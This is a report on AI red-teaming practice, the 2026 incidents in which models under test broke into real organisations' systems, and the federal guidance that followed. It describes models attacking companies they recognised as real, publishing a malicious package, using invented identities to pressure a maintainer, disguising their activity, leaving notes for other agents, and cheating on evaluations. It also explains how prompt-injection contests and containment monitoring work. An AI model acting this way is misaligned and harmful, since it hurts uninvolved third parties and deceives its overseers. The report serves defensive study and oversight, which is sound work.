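Security testers are used to treating a minor flaw as a possible step towards a serious one, as CAISI's team did with ChatGPT Agent. Machine-learning researchers alone might have hijacked the agent without noticing the software flaws, and a conventional penetration tester might have found those flaws but given up when the AI protections held. Combining the two skill sets matters because, as Sinha and colleagues explain, components that are each secure can still be vulnerable when they interact.

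UK AISI's work with OpenAI in the same year also needed two kinds of expertise. From May 2025, the institute's biosecurity and red-teaming specialists attacked the safeguards that stop ChatGPT from helping with biological weapons, looking for universal jailbreaks, which work on a wide range of forbidden questions. They also tested the whole product and found configuration flaws that a test of the model alone would have missed. These flaws let harmful material in or out without triggering moderation.

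UK AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed reports, but its testers had advantages that real attackers would not. OpenAI gave them versions of its models without some of the usual guardrails, let them read the reasoning of its safety monitors and switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. An outside firm with only an ordinary customer's account would probably have found less, however good its staff, so UK AISI's success was not due to skill alone.

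Automation is making some of this work cheaper. CAISI used ChatGPT Agent to help find the agent's own flaws. By August 2026 OpenAI was using AI models to search its own systems for excessive permissions, configuration errors and unintended connections, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment*. Customers of a firm that only searches for such errors may soon be able to do this themselves.

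### Many attackers and many attempts

Some firms' main asset is access to outside testers. Gray Swan's contest to hijack AI agents, organised with UK AISI and several developers in late 2025, drew 464 participants competing for $40,000. Over three weeks they made 271,588 distinct attempts, of which 8,648 (about one in 31) succeeded. At least one attempt succeeded against each of the 13 models (Dziemian and colleagues).

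The contest had 41 scenarios, divided between agents that used software tools, wrote code or operated a screen. Each participant controlled one item that the agent would read, such as an email or a web page. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent take a specified harmful action and hide this from the user in its final reply. In one scenario, the attack had to make the agent mark an email about an urgent deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. In most cases, a program checked the action and a language model judged the reply. The organisers hid the models' names so that participants would not all choose the same target.

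Success rates ranged from 0.5 per cent of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could see the agent's earlier conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause, advantages real attackers would seldom have. But they had only one turn, whereas a real attacker might be able to follow up. Newer models have replaced most of those in the contest, so the method is now more interesting than the ranking.

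Dziemian and colleagues identified five families of attack that worked, with minor changes, across several models and scenarios. Four people each supplied one of these families single-handedly. A firm with ten good testers might not have employed any of them, which is the best argument for using a crowd. But crowds also spread knowledge of the attacks, which a small private test largely avoids.

Large numbers of attempts matter for a mathematical reason too. If an attack succeeds with probability p each time and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

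1 − (1 − p)^k

The term in brackets is the chance that one attempt fails. Raising it to the power k gives the chance that all k attempts fail. An attack that works 1 per cent of the time therefore has a chance of 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent, of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. For an attack that works 0.5 per cent of the time, the chance is 39 per cent. An attacker who can send emails for free can keep trying despite such low success rates.

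Independence is a strong assumption, though. Suppose an attack always works against one company in a hundred and never against the others. Its average success rate is still 1 per cent, but an attacker facing one of the other 99 companies can repeat it for ever without success. Real attacks fall between these extremes.

In CAISI's earlier hijacking trials, making 25 attempts instead of one raised the average success rate from 57 to 80 per cent. The formula for independent attempts, each with a 57 per cent chance of success, would have predicted almost 100 per cent, because 25 failures in a row would have been rarer than one in a billion. Some of the agent's defences must therefore have held almost every time. The formula can also underestimate success, because a human attacker learns from each failure and may do better on the next attempt.

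Reflection's report shows that a low attack success rate can be misleading. Gray Swan tested Beam with Shade, an automated attacker that made up to 200 attempts in each scenario. Attempts seldom worked in any field. Shade succeeded at least once in fewer than half of the biology and chemistry scenarios, but in most scenarios involving cyber attacks, influence operations, general harmful content and hijacking (*Beam Model Technical Report*). A buyer might overestimate the model's safety if shown only the share of successful attempts, or underestimate it if shown only the share of broken scenarios. Testers should report both figures and the number of attempts allowed.

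### Reconstructing what happened

After a test, someone has to work out what the agent did. CAISI read the records of models attempting Cybench, a public set of 40 hacking tasks, and found that some had looked up the answers online. It found three such cases for OpenAI's GPT-5 and one for the company's o3. An automatic grader would have counted all four as evidence of hacking skill. Incident investigators routinely do similar work when they reconstruct a break-in from the traces an intruder leaves.

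AI systems make incident response harder. In NIST's programme for a workshop on AI incidents, James Perry, who leads incident response at the security firm CrowdStrike, describes AI infrastructure as short-lived and often unlogged. Robert Saul of Amazon Web Services adds that organisations must set up logging of prompts before an incident. He also expects containment to involve awkward choices, such as whether to stop an agent halfway through a task or cut off a source of information that other systems need.

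Kyriakos Lambros of Zenity, an AI security company, thinks existing incident plans still apply but have gaps. One gap is that investigators can't reproduce what a model did unless someone recorded the conditions in advance. For red-teaming, this means deciding what to log before the first attack, and a firm with investigators on its staff is likely to think of this. CrowdStrike, Amazon and Zenity all sell services in this area. CrowdStrike's framework for investigating attacks on AI was still a draft.

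A victim's own staff sometimes start investigating an intrusion before outside investigators arrive. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By the time OpenAI's teams made contact, Hugging Face's staff had already begun to contain the intrusion and to reconstruct it using open-source models.

### Findings a developer can fix

Developers get little use from a successful attack they cannot repeat or understand. Penetration testers learn to write reports for both the engineers who fix the system and the managers who pay for the work. Sinha and colleagues expect a red team to demonstrate the weakness and make a fair case for how serious it is, and the system's owner to work with the team on a remedy. For an AI system, the report should also give the model version, the testers' access, and the number of attempts per success.

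A machine-learning team may report only how often its attacks succeed. UK AISI's reports to OpenAI were specific enough to lead to changes in the product's code, the enforcement of its policies, and the training of the classifiers that detect dangerous requests. The teams met about once a week, and the institute attacked the safeguards again after each round of changes. By the end, anyone trying to develop a universal jailbreak would have set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned the account (OpenAI). A firm that delivers a single report and leaves cannot retest a developer's safeguards in this way.

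### A branch of cybersecurity?

Most of these skills existed before modern AI. Sinha and colleagues conclude that AI red-teaming is a "domain-specific evolution" of cyber red-teaming and that the two communities should merge. They argue that attackers will exploit weaknesses in either the model or the software around it, so a team that tests only one isn't imitating an attacker. Computer security already has rules of engagement, disclosure procedures and shared tools, and extending these would be quicker and cheaper than creating new ones. The field has also adapted to new technologies before, including the internet and cloud computing.

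The evidence comes from a review of 99 papers on AI red-teaming and 69 on cyber red-teaming. None of the cyber papers mentioned a team exploiting an AI component, and none of the AI papers reported planning the engagement beforehand or exploiting ordinary software. The review covers published research, so it may miss what firms do for paying clients. Three of the paper's seven authors work at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which the US Defense Department funds, and they naturally know the strengths of established security practice well.

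Supporters of a separate field reply that AI is fundamentally different from other software, and that cybersecurity would impose the wrong structure while the technology is changing quickly. Some want separate centres for reporting AI weaknesses, and separate rewards for finding them. CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent is evidence against complete separation, because neither the cybersecurity half nor the AI half would have been enough alone. But there are at least four reasons why merging the two fields does not mean that security firms can already test AI.

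First, models are unpredictable. A conventional exploit tends to work whenever the conditions are right, whereas the attack on ChatGPT Agent failed about half the time. When Dziemian and colleagues reran attacks that had succeeded in their contest, many failed against the same model. If a developer tries a reported attack once and it fails, the weakness may still be there.

Many weaknesses in AI systems also have no patch. Researchers have known for more than a decade that small changes to a picture can fool an image classifier, and they have made little progress in preventing it. Sinha and colleagues point out that conventional security has unfixable problems too, such as Spectre, a family of flaws in modern processors. Defenders manage these by adding layers of protection and making attacks harder. The comparison is fair, but for AI systems the unfixable weaknesses are among the most important.

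The one-day repair of ChatGPT Agent may therefore not indicate how quickly future attacks can be fixed. OpenAI doesn't say which part of the attack it fixed, but it probably repaired the conventional software flaws, which engineers can often correct in a day. Nobody has a general cure for hijacking. After government testers found a universal jailbreak in Anthropic's safeguards, the company rebuilt its whole safeguard system instead of trying to patch the jailbreak (CyberScoop).

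Biology is a third difficulty, because a penetration tester can tell whether he has taken control of a server but not whether a model's instructions for growing a pathogen would work. Sinha and colleagues recommend consulting virologists and chemists about weapons, and psychologists about harm to users. A firm can hire these experts by the day, but a government can't judge from the firm's reputation for breaking into networks whether it has chosen good ones.

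Finally, testing an AI system often involves measurement, and security firms have less experience with measuring than with breaking into systems. Even deciding whether a model refused a request can be difficult. When Reflection asked three people to classify each of 600 replies, their agreement was only 0.6 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It rose to 0.8 when refusing and changing the subject counted as the same answer (*Beam Model Technical Report*).

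A test in which no attacks succeed needs similar care. In one of Reflection's in-house tests, a rival model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, resisted a fixed hijacking message in all 949 trials. If the trials were independent, an attack with a true success rate of about 0.3 per cent would still fail every time in roughly one in twenty such tests. The result is even weaker evidence of how the model would handle an attacker who changes the message. Machine-learning teams regularly deal with such questions, which is a good reason to pair them with a security firm instead of replacing them with one.

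### Commercial and in-house testers compared

None of the studies and company reports described above gave security firms and in-house teams the same model, access, time and definition of success, so they can't show whether firms do better. The closest comparison is Reflection's list of the tests it ran on Beam before release. The company bought 1,000 hours of red-teaming from Handshake and 500 from Mercor. Its own staff made more than 2,000 attempts over 96 hours, with help from automated attackers in some fields. The report doesn't compare how many serious weaknesses each group found, and the groups didn't all test the same things.

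Some of the stronger results from outside firms are due to the attack method rather than to who ran the test. In Reflection's own hijacking tests, which used one fixed message, Beam followed the planted instruction in only 3 or 4 per cent of trials. Gray Swan's Shade, which could keep trying new messages, found a successful injection in most of its scenarios. A developer could run an adaptive attacker itself.

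Reflection's own testing and Irregular's outside evaluation largely agreed on Beam's hacking ability. Both found Beam useful for limited tasks but unable to complete a long attack without help. Irregular wrote the tests for both, including the 50 private challenges that Reflection ran, which makes their agreement less reassuring.

Several groups also tested ChatGPT Agent. FAR.AI, a research non-profit, spent 40 hours on it and found three partial vulnerabilities, according to VentureBeat. It also criticised the product for relying heavily on monitoring that might become a single point of failure. CAISI found a complete attack, but it had early access and was looking for something different, so the two results don't show which team was better. A government that employs its own testers and also hires firms could find out which are better fairly cheaply by having both test the same system separately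 and counting the serious weaknesses that only one of them found.

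## How a commercial attack test is run, and how tests reached real systems in 2026

Irregular, the firm that evaluated Beam, also tests unreleased models for the largest AI developers. In 2026, some of those models left its simulated networks and broke into real organisations' systems. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains how the firm normally works and what went wrong. The customers in these tests were developers, but DSIT bought similar work from the firm when it was called Pattern Labs. Any government that orders a capability evaluation has to settle the same questions.

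### From request to report

A test starts with a risk the customer wants to know about. In the case Irregular describes most fully, its customers and its own threat modellers wanted to know whether a model could help a dishonest employee at a medium-sized company get at sensitive data in a production database, the live one the business runs on. The control at this stage is an agreed scope, which should specify whether the model may use the internet and who is responsible for blocking access. Irregular now plans to document each test's set-up and assumptions more clearly with its customers, "to prevent future misunderstandings."

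Irregular's engineers then build the imaginary company. The model has to survey its systems, find and use private keys, learn about the network, extract the data and try to avoid detection. The company also needs a name that no real company or website uses. Irregular recommends checking this before each run, because somebody may register the name after an earlier check. Internet standards reserve a few domain endings, such as ".example", that nobody can register. Using one would be safer, but a model might recognise the ending as a sign of a test.

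Next, the testers get access to the model, often with some protections turned off. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which the models ran without the classifiers and monitoring that guard the public versions. The models kept their safety training, so they were not the "helpful-only" versions that Anthropic sometimes uses in testing. When the usual protections are off, testers have to rely on containment instead. These tests ran on dedicated machines with no access to Anthropic's sensitive internal systems or customer data, which protected Anthropic and its customers but did not protect anyone else on the internet.

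The firm then runs its scenarios at least thousands of times before a release, on the new model, a baseline model and often several others, changing the settings to cover different threats. This typically takes 48 to 72 hours. At 5,000 runs in 72 hours, about 69 finish every hour, which is too many for staff to watch, so the controls have to be automatic. A barrier blocks traffic to the outside world, and a program monitors the runs and stops any that stray. Somebody also has to confirm beforehand that the barrier works. Anthropic concedes that checking every route to the internet before the tests and monitoring the logs in real time would have revealed the problem sooner.

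The last control is reviewing the logs after the test. If a person needed 15 minutes to read each transcript, 5,000 of them would take 1,250 hours. Software can do most of the reading, but nearly everything in a hacking test looks suspicious, and Irregular says existing tools flag most of the attacks the model is supposed to make. The firm reports incidents in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations. If the rate were exactly one in 10,000, and a program caught every incident but also flagged 1 per cent of the runs without one, reviewers would have to dismiss about 100 false alarms for each real incident.

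This explains why the transcripts are hard to review, but not why nobody noticed the traffic. On a network that should be sealed, any connection to a public address is a fault, whatever the model is trying to do, and a simple rule can detect it. Anthropic accepts that both companies could have examined the network logs more thoroughly.

Finally, the firm tells the developer whether the model is a security concern. An unnoticed attack outside the simulation can distort this assessment too. The model had to retrieve hidden text inside the simulation, so if it attacked a real company instead, it would probably have failed the task, and the run would be recorded as an ordinary failure.

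### The breaches

Anthropic began looking for such incidents in July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems belonging to three organisations. The earliest cases dated from April and had gone unnoticed for about three months. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not detected the activity either.

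All six runs involved Irregular's test environment. According to the prompt, the model was in a simulation without internet access, but the machines had a live connection. Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding with Irregular and says neither company knew about it.

The most serious breach came from the scenario with the dishonest employee. Irregular's engineers had made up a company name without noticing that it matched a little-known real domain. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its simulated target, found the real company online and attacked that instead. It extracted credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data.

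In another scenario, Claude Mythos 5 found setup instructions that told a made-up company's new programmers to install a software package that did not exist. It wrote a malicious package with that name and published it on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The model had to persist to open an account there, and at one point it tried to raise money for a phone number so that it could get an email address. The package stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company that routinely scans new packages for malware, and the model used that company's credentials to reach more of its infrastructure.

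An internal research model caused the remaining breach. When the model could not reach its fictional target, it scanned roughly 9,000 others and broke into one company's web application. In all three breaches, the models used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords. In September 2026 Reuters reported that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth hacking incident, which these figures do not include.

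OpenAI (2026) describes a very similar failure in Irregular's tests of its models. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access, and one model exploited a real website whose name matched the fictional target's. It also found credentials and used them to operate the site. Bloomberg reports that Meta and Google also disclosed hacking incidents in tests overseen by Irregular. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, cites an NPR report that Meta's AI breached an outside firm because of an error in the sandbox, the sealed environment in which a test is supposed to take place. Johnson also cites a Wall Street Journal report that Google's Gemini hacked three companies.

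Irregular and Anthropic disagree about how many things went wrong. Irregular says that all the later disclosures concern the issue Anthropic first reported, and that the issue came from a single scenario. Anthropic describes three scenarios, only one of which involved the matching name. Both could be right if Irregular means that one faulty setting caused all the problems. The difference affects the remedy, because a better choice of name might have prevented four of Anthropic's six runs, whereas closing the connection would have prevented all six.

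### How likely is a breach?

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. If every run carried that risk independently, the chance of at least one breach in a campaign of 5,000 runs would be

1 − (1 − 1/23,500)^5,000 ≈ 0.19

or about 19 per cent. A firm that ran one such campaign a month would have a 92 per cent chance of at least one breach within a year. An event can therefore be very rare per run and still be something that a busy testing firm should expect.

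The runs were not independent, though, because four of the six shared one faulty scenario. Once Irregular had chosen the unlucky name and the connection was open, every run of that scenario carried the same risk. Counting each faulty scenario once leaves three events instead of six, which lowers the estimated chance for a 5,000-run campaign to about 10 per cent. With so few events, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval is wide, from about 2 to 27 per cent.

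Averages of this kind are of little help to the customer of a particular campaign, because the risk depends heavily on whether that campaign includes a faulty scenario. If a faulty scenario leads to a breach in 1 per cent of its runs and the firm runs it 500 times, the chance of at least one breach is over 99 per cent. Without a faulty scenario, the chance may be close to zero. Checking each scenario carefully before the campaign should therefore reduce the risk more than running each one fewer times.

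Anthropic also doesn't say in how many of the 141,006 runs the connection was open. If it was open in only a small share of them, the risk in those runs was much higher than one in 23,500.

### Configuration error and model conduct

Dan Lahav, Irregular's chief executive, blames human error and time pressure. At a Bloomberg event in London, he said "the isolation guards were not set up as they were intended" for these tests, and that the models had not subverted any safeguards (Bloomberg). Irregular also says the real domain lacked several common protections, so most leading models could easily have exploited it. The company believes the incident shows nothing notable about any particular model.

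Critics agree that the configuration was at fault. Some cybersecurity experts told reporters that properly configured guardrails might have prevented some of the breaches. According to Johnson, experts also said that the developers' test environments that summer lacked both adequate technical controls and outside monitoring. Bloomberg complains that Lahav has disclosed few technical details and that his 11,000-word essay in August discussed the future of AI security instead. Without those details, outsiders can't tell which setting was wrong, who should have checked it, or why the same mistake affected several customers.

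Lahav called the fix "actually very straightforward" and said the firm made it the same day. The quick fix is reassuring, but it raises doubts about the checks. An equally simple test in April, such as trying to open a public website from inside the range, would probably have found the fault.

A sealed network would have kept all six of Anthropic's runs away from real systems, but that doesn't excuse the models' behaviour. Opus 4.7 recognised in each of its four runs that the system it was attacking was real, and carried on every time. In two of them, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. Mythos 5 noted early on that if the internet was real, publishing the package would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution." It then convinced itself that the whole thing was staged, because it didn't recognise the organisations that vouched for the websites' identities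 and took the machines' date, 2026, as proof. Only the research model stopped when it concluded that its target was real.

Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, meaning that the models were not pursuing aims of their own. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but there is a good argument for it, since the company had told the models something false and realistic-looking targets are normal in such exercises. The false prompt excuses much of what the models did early in each run, but much less of what a model did after writing down that its target was real. Anthropic itself says that Mythos 5's efforts to publish the package fell short of ideal behaviour, whatever the model believed.

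The newest of the three models behaved best. Anthropic does not draw strong conclusions from this, because the models faced different scenarios and nobody designed the incidents as an experiment.

The instructions were also vague about scope. Irregular says that they included the target's addresses inside the simulation, but listing those addresses didn't forbid attacks on anything else. Anthropic says that its prompt set no limits on where to look for the hidden text, and thinks that Claude would probably have stayed off the internet if the prompt had clearly stated what was in and out of scope.

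### The British government's own incident

Three days before Anthropic's announcement, agents in a test at UK AISI were attacking real people's software. AISI had written down the test's scope more carefully than Anthropic had, and no commercial contractor was involved. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs between 25 and 28 July 2026.

The test used seven models to compare an existing cyber range with a new one. UK AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would, and had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. According to OpenAI, the agents had to break into three connected simulated environments and retrieve hidden text. The prompt listed the networks in scope and several systems out of scope, but it did not cover what the agents were allowed to do on the open internet.

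Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. In the most serious sequence, it tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. This is a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software they already trust. Mythos 5 researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When somebody publicly challenged the code, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. Mythos 5 also sent files to real people and tried to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run the files.

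Agents also helped one another. One left public messages on GitHub, the site where programmers share code, offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge. It also left instructions for reusing its accounts, which later agents found. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, the only other model to stray, reused an access token that another developer's agent had left in public view. In the same run, it tried to put a server with attack code on the public internet, but the setup failed.

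UK AISI's rate of one run in 12 can't be compared directly with Irregular's rate of fewer than one in 10,000, because UK AISI counted any action outside the scope, including failed attempts, while Anthropic counted only successful break-ins. UK AISI's runs were also not independent, since some agents built on what others had left behind. Even so, the results differed widely between models. Agents acted outside the scope in nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5, one of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol, and none of the 44 with the other five models.

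UK AISI admits several mistakes. In some runs, an error in the prompt made the task appear impossible to solve within the permitted scope, and the institute suspects that models are more likely to break the rules when a task is nearly impossible. But agents also left the permitted scope in runs where they had everything they needed. The institute had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

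It also had no dedicated monitoring of the test as it ran. Its general security monitoring raised the alarm when data left through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff ended all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alarm, which limited the activity to three days. The activity might have continued for longer if the agent had not used Tor.

The model's conduct explains more here than in Irregular's tests. The internet connection was intentional, the prompt contained no claim that the agent was offline, and nobody had asked the agent to deceive anyone. UK AISI is not certain when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world, so it is hard to judge how culpable the behaviour was. By late October the institute had published a separate analysis of why Mythos 5 attempted the supply-chain attack.

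Out-Law, the news service of the law firm Pinsent Masons, reported that some commentators wondered whether the summer's incidents were a stunt to advertise the new models' power. That is hard to believe of UK AISI's report, because the institute sells no models and much of the report describes its own mistakes.

A government therefore does not avoid the problem by employing its own testers. Both commercial and public testers ran powerful models with reduced safeguards, relied on containment that had been adequate for weaker models, and had no monitor that could have stopped a run in time.

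### Should tests have live internet access?

Irregular and UK AISI still want some tests to use the internet. Real attackers look things up, download tools and search for information their victims have left in public. Without internet access, a model may fail at an attack it could complete for a criminal, and its developer might then release it with too few safeguards. For this reason, Irregular argues that cutting off the internet can defeat the purpose of a test. The argument is strongest for long scenarios in which finding information is part of the task. Most of Anthropic's cyber evaluations run without an internet connection.

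The main objection to tests that reach real systems is that the people who bear the risk never agreed to it. A programmer who maintains an open-source project in his spare time gains nothing from dealing with an AI agent's false identities. UK AISI's incident did no known harm, but the institute acknowledges that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that avoiding it depended on people being vigilant.

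Live access can also distort the measurements it is meant to improve. CAISI has caught models looking up the answers to hacking tasks, and in July 2026 UK AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. When agents leave accounts and advice for their successors, later runs no longer start from the same position as earlier ones.

Simulations can reveal some of the same behaviour without putting third parties at risk. In September 2026, UK AISI found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. However, an agent may realise that it is in a simulation. According to AISI, an agent in one of the institute's sandboxes in April identified UK AISI by name and inferred who one of its human operators was. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would elsewhere, or worse if it concludes that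 its actions have no real consequences.

The practical disagreement is about how much access to allow, and a list of approved websites does not settle it. UK AISI's agents might reasonably have needed GitHub to download tools, but Mythos 5 also submitted its malicious code there. The gateway would have to let agents download from the site but not post to it. For software packages, a tester can keep a private copy of the registry, so that agents can install packages from it and anything they publish there never reaches the public. In Irregular's test, such a copy would have kept Mythos 5's package from the public with little loss of realism.

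UK AISI is building finer controls into its cyber ranges and will require its staff to justify internet access each time instead of granting it by default. The access rule seems reasonable for contractors too, and a government could write it into the scope.

### The federal guidance of October 2026

On 16 October 2026 NIST's CAISSI, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian networks, issued joint guidance called *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*. Using "SI" as short for "super intelligence", it sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, including testing firms as well as developers. It is particularly meant for those working with unreleased agents "with reduced safeguards", according to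 CISA, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

The agencies define a new kind of event, the "SI control incident". Unlike an ordinary security incident, in which somebody attacks a computer system, a control incident originates with the AI system itself. The system takes significant actions that nobody instructed, and these compromise the policies or controls that define its task or keep it under human oversight. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the policies may be explicit or implicit. Implicit policies are important in the Irregular cases because no written rule specified where Claude should not look, but everyone involved understood that it was not supposed to attack a real company.

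To contain agents, the agencies recommend that operators give each agent only the access its task requires, discard infrastructure after one use, and limit network access to a strict list of approved destinations, reached through a monitored gateway. They also advise operators to assume that agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations, and to look for places where an agent could leave a note for another agent or a way to get back in later. UK AISI's agents used GitHub to leave notes for other agents.

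Monitoring should cover the model, the software that runs it, the host machine and the network. Operators should define each agent's boundaries in advance and prevent it from interfering with the monitors or their logs. The agencies also suggest placing canaries, decoys that raise an alarm when an agent goes somewhere it shouldn't. A canary avoids the problem of suspicious-looking transcripts because it responds to where the agent has gone rather than how its activity looks.

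The agencies warn against leaving this work entirely to other AI systems. Chris Painter, METR's president, told Congress in October that developers rely almost entirely on AI to monitor and restrain their models in tests, because there is too much data for people to read (Johnson). The guidance calls for both people and AI systems to attack the controls before anyone depends on them. It allows AI to do so only where "out-of-scope actions could not result in harm to critical systems."

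Operators should write policies for shutting down a test. The Vanguard USA lists what should trigger a shutdown: unintended activity, a failure of the controls, and a monitor that stops working or shows signs of tampering. The last trigger is particularly useful because it means a test may not continue unobserved. Affected runs should shut down automatically, and similar agents should pause while people investigate. Staff should then revoke any credentials the agent obtained, rebuild the environment, and keep the logs and the model as evidence.

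Before restarting a test after an incident, the operator should confirm that the monitors, logs, network limits and shutdown mechanisms all work, and that the new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it. Senior leaders should allow a test to start or restart only if they are satisfied with the risk. One risk assessment can cover many runs, so even a firm with a 72-hour deadline could assess a family of scenarios in advance and repeat only the quick checks, such as whether a fictional name is still unused.

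The agencies also advise organisations to hire independent auditors to assess their controls. Some critics want more of this work to go to established cybersecurity companies. Johnson reports that they complain Anthropic and OpenAI depend too much on a few little-known non-profits and private research organisations, such as METR and Redwood Research. Irregular's errors are a reason not to assume that a security firm would be more careful, although an auditor who only inspects controls has less opportunity to cause a breach than one who runs tests.

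The strict list of allowed destinations would probably have prevented the Irregular breaches if someone had checked it. It might not have stopped UK AISI's agents if GitHub had been on the list. The guidance is voluntary, but the lawyers writing in National Law Review expect it to become a standard for judging whether a company acted reasonably.

In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive of the security vendor Mitiga objects that the agencies wrote for the organisations running agents and not for those the agents attack. He counts roughly 30 incidents that four developers disclosed between July and October, and estimates the true number at over 80. About half of them reached an outside party. He also criticises the definition of a control incident because it leaves out actions that an attacker causes by prompt injection. Mythos 5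 tried to plant hidden instructions for other AI systems. If one of those systems had followed them, its actions might not have counted as a control incident, although the damage to its owner would have been the same.

NIST also plans to update its main manual on incident response, possibly with a separate part on misuse, malfunctions and other unintended actions by AI systems, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. Participants in the workshop behind these plans warned that agents may fail faster than people can respond. In UK AISI's case, people responded within an hour of the alarm, but the agents had already been active for three days.

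## How attack techniques can spread from testing

A sealed network can stop an agent from harming outsiders during a test, but it does nothing to protect the material that remains afterwards, such as working attacks, the programs that found them and records of what the model did. Testers need this material to get weaknesses fixed, but an attacker could use much of it too.

### What a test leaves behind

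The table ranks six kinds of material, starting with the one that would most help an outsider who obtained it. The ranking is a judgement, and a particular item may be much more or less helpful than its rank indicates.

| Material | Help to an outsider | What makes it useless |
|---|---|---|
| Access to a model with reduced safeguards | Very high: harmful help on many subjects, with no attack needed | The developer cancels the access, which is quick once it notices |
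| Automated attack tools | High: they keep producing new attacks | Very little, because blocking one attack leaves the tool working |
| Reusable methods | High: one idea may work on many models | New training or added protections, one developer at a time |
| Attack datasets | Moderate: many examples, some out of date | Developers train their models on the examples or block them |
| Single findings | Moderate: one way into one product | A repair, sometimes within a day |
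| Run transcripts | Usually low: useful details in a mass of text | New passwords, but nothing can recall a harmful answer |

The order changes when the same material is ranked by how long it stays useful. Automated tools last longest, followed by reusable methods, while a single software flaw may be useless within a week. Ordinary software offers evidence of this. When Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) described a kit for breaking into iPhones, Apple's latest software already resisted it, but several groups of attackers had acquired advanced techniques from such tools and could adapt them to newly found flaws.

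The danger of test transcripts is easy to underestimate. In a demonstration that The New York Times attended, UK AISI's testers got a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. The developer can train the model to refuse next time, but the transcript still contains the answer. Testers who study biological or chemical weapons therefore have to protect transcripts of successful attacks as carefully as the attack methods.

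### How the material gets out

The most ordinary way for attack techniques to spread is for testers to change jobs. A tester who leaves a firm still knows which ideas worked, even after she returns her laptop. Governments can't avoid this by employing their own testers. UK AISI recruits from technology companies and intelligence agencies, and some of its staff call their time there a "tour of duty", so they presumably expect to leave. A contract can forbid testers to reveal secrets, but secrets are hard to separate from the general skill that makes an experienced tester worth hiring.

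Techniques also spread through a firm's ordinary work. If Gray Swan improves Shade, its automated attacker, while working for one developer, the next customer can get the better version. This benefits customers and is one reason to hire a specialist. But a government that has paid for a new way to get weapons advice out of a model may not want that method in a commercial product. The contract needs to state which attacks the firm may reuse, and for whom.

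In a public competition, several hundred people learn which attacks work, and most of them have no employer to hold them to secrecy. Subcontractors bring in more people and more computers, some of which the government may not know about. Thieves can break into any of these computers. Testers may also publish their methods deliberately, to warn others or to advertise their skill.

An agent under test can also publish attack material itself, without an insider leaking it or a thief stealing it. In the 2026 incidents, Mythos 5's malicious package and the instructions that UK AISI's agents left for one another on GitHub both became public. Containment therefore protects a test's secrets as well as the people outside it.

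### The thefts at Trenchant

The clearest example of an insider selling attack tools comes from ordinary software. Trenchant, a unit of the US defence contractor L3Harris, makes hacking tools exclusively for the US government and its allies. They include zero-day exploits, which use flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. Over about three years, Trenchant's former general manager, Peter Williams, sold at least eight exploit components to a Russian broker. He pleaded guilty to two counts of stealing trade secrets in October 2025, according to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty*. In February 2026 a judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison and ordered him to forfeit $1.3 million, a house and luxury watches, according to the department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*.

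Williams had once worked for Australia's signals intelligence agency. Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer* reports that he approached the broker in April 2022 under the name John Taylor and sold his first exploit for about $240,000 in cryptocurrency. In a later contract, the broker promised $2 million for a single tool. The broker agreed to pay more if the code kept working, and in one case $10,000 a month for support. In total, the broker promised him over $4 million.

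Trenchant kept its sensitive code on an air-gapped network, which has no connection to the internet. Williams copied the code onto a portable hard drive, moved it to his own computer and removed anything that pointed to him or the company, all without setting off any alarms. When Trenchant learned in October 2024 that a foreign broker had one of its components, it put Williams in charge of the person running the internal inquiry. The inquiry concluded that nobody had compromised the secure network, apart from a former employee who had improperly gone online from an air-gapped device. Williams signed his last contract in June 2025, knowing that the FBI was investigating.

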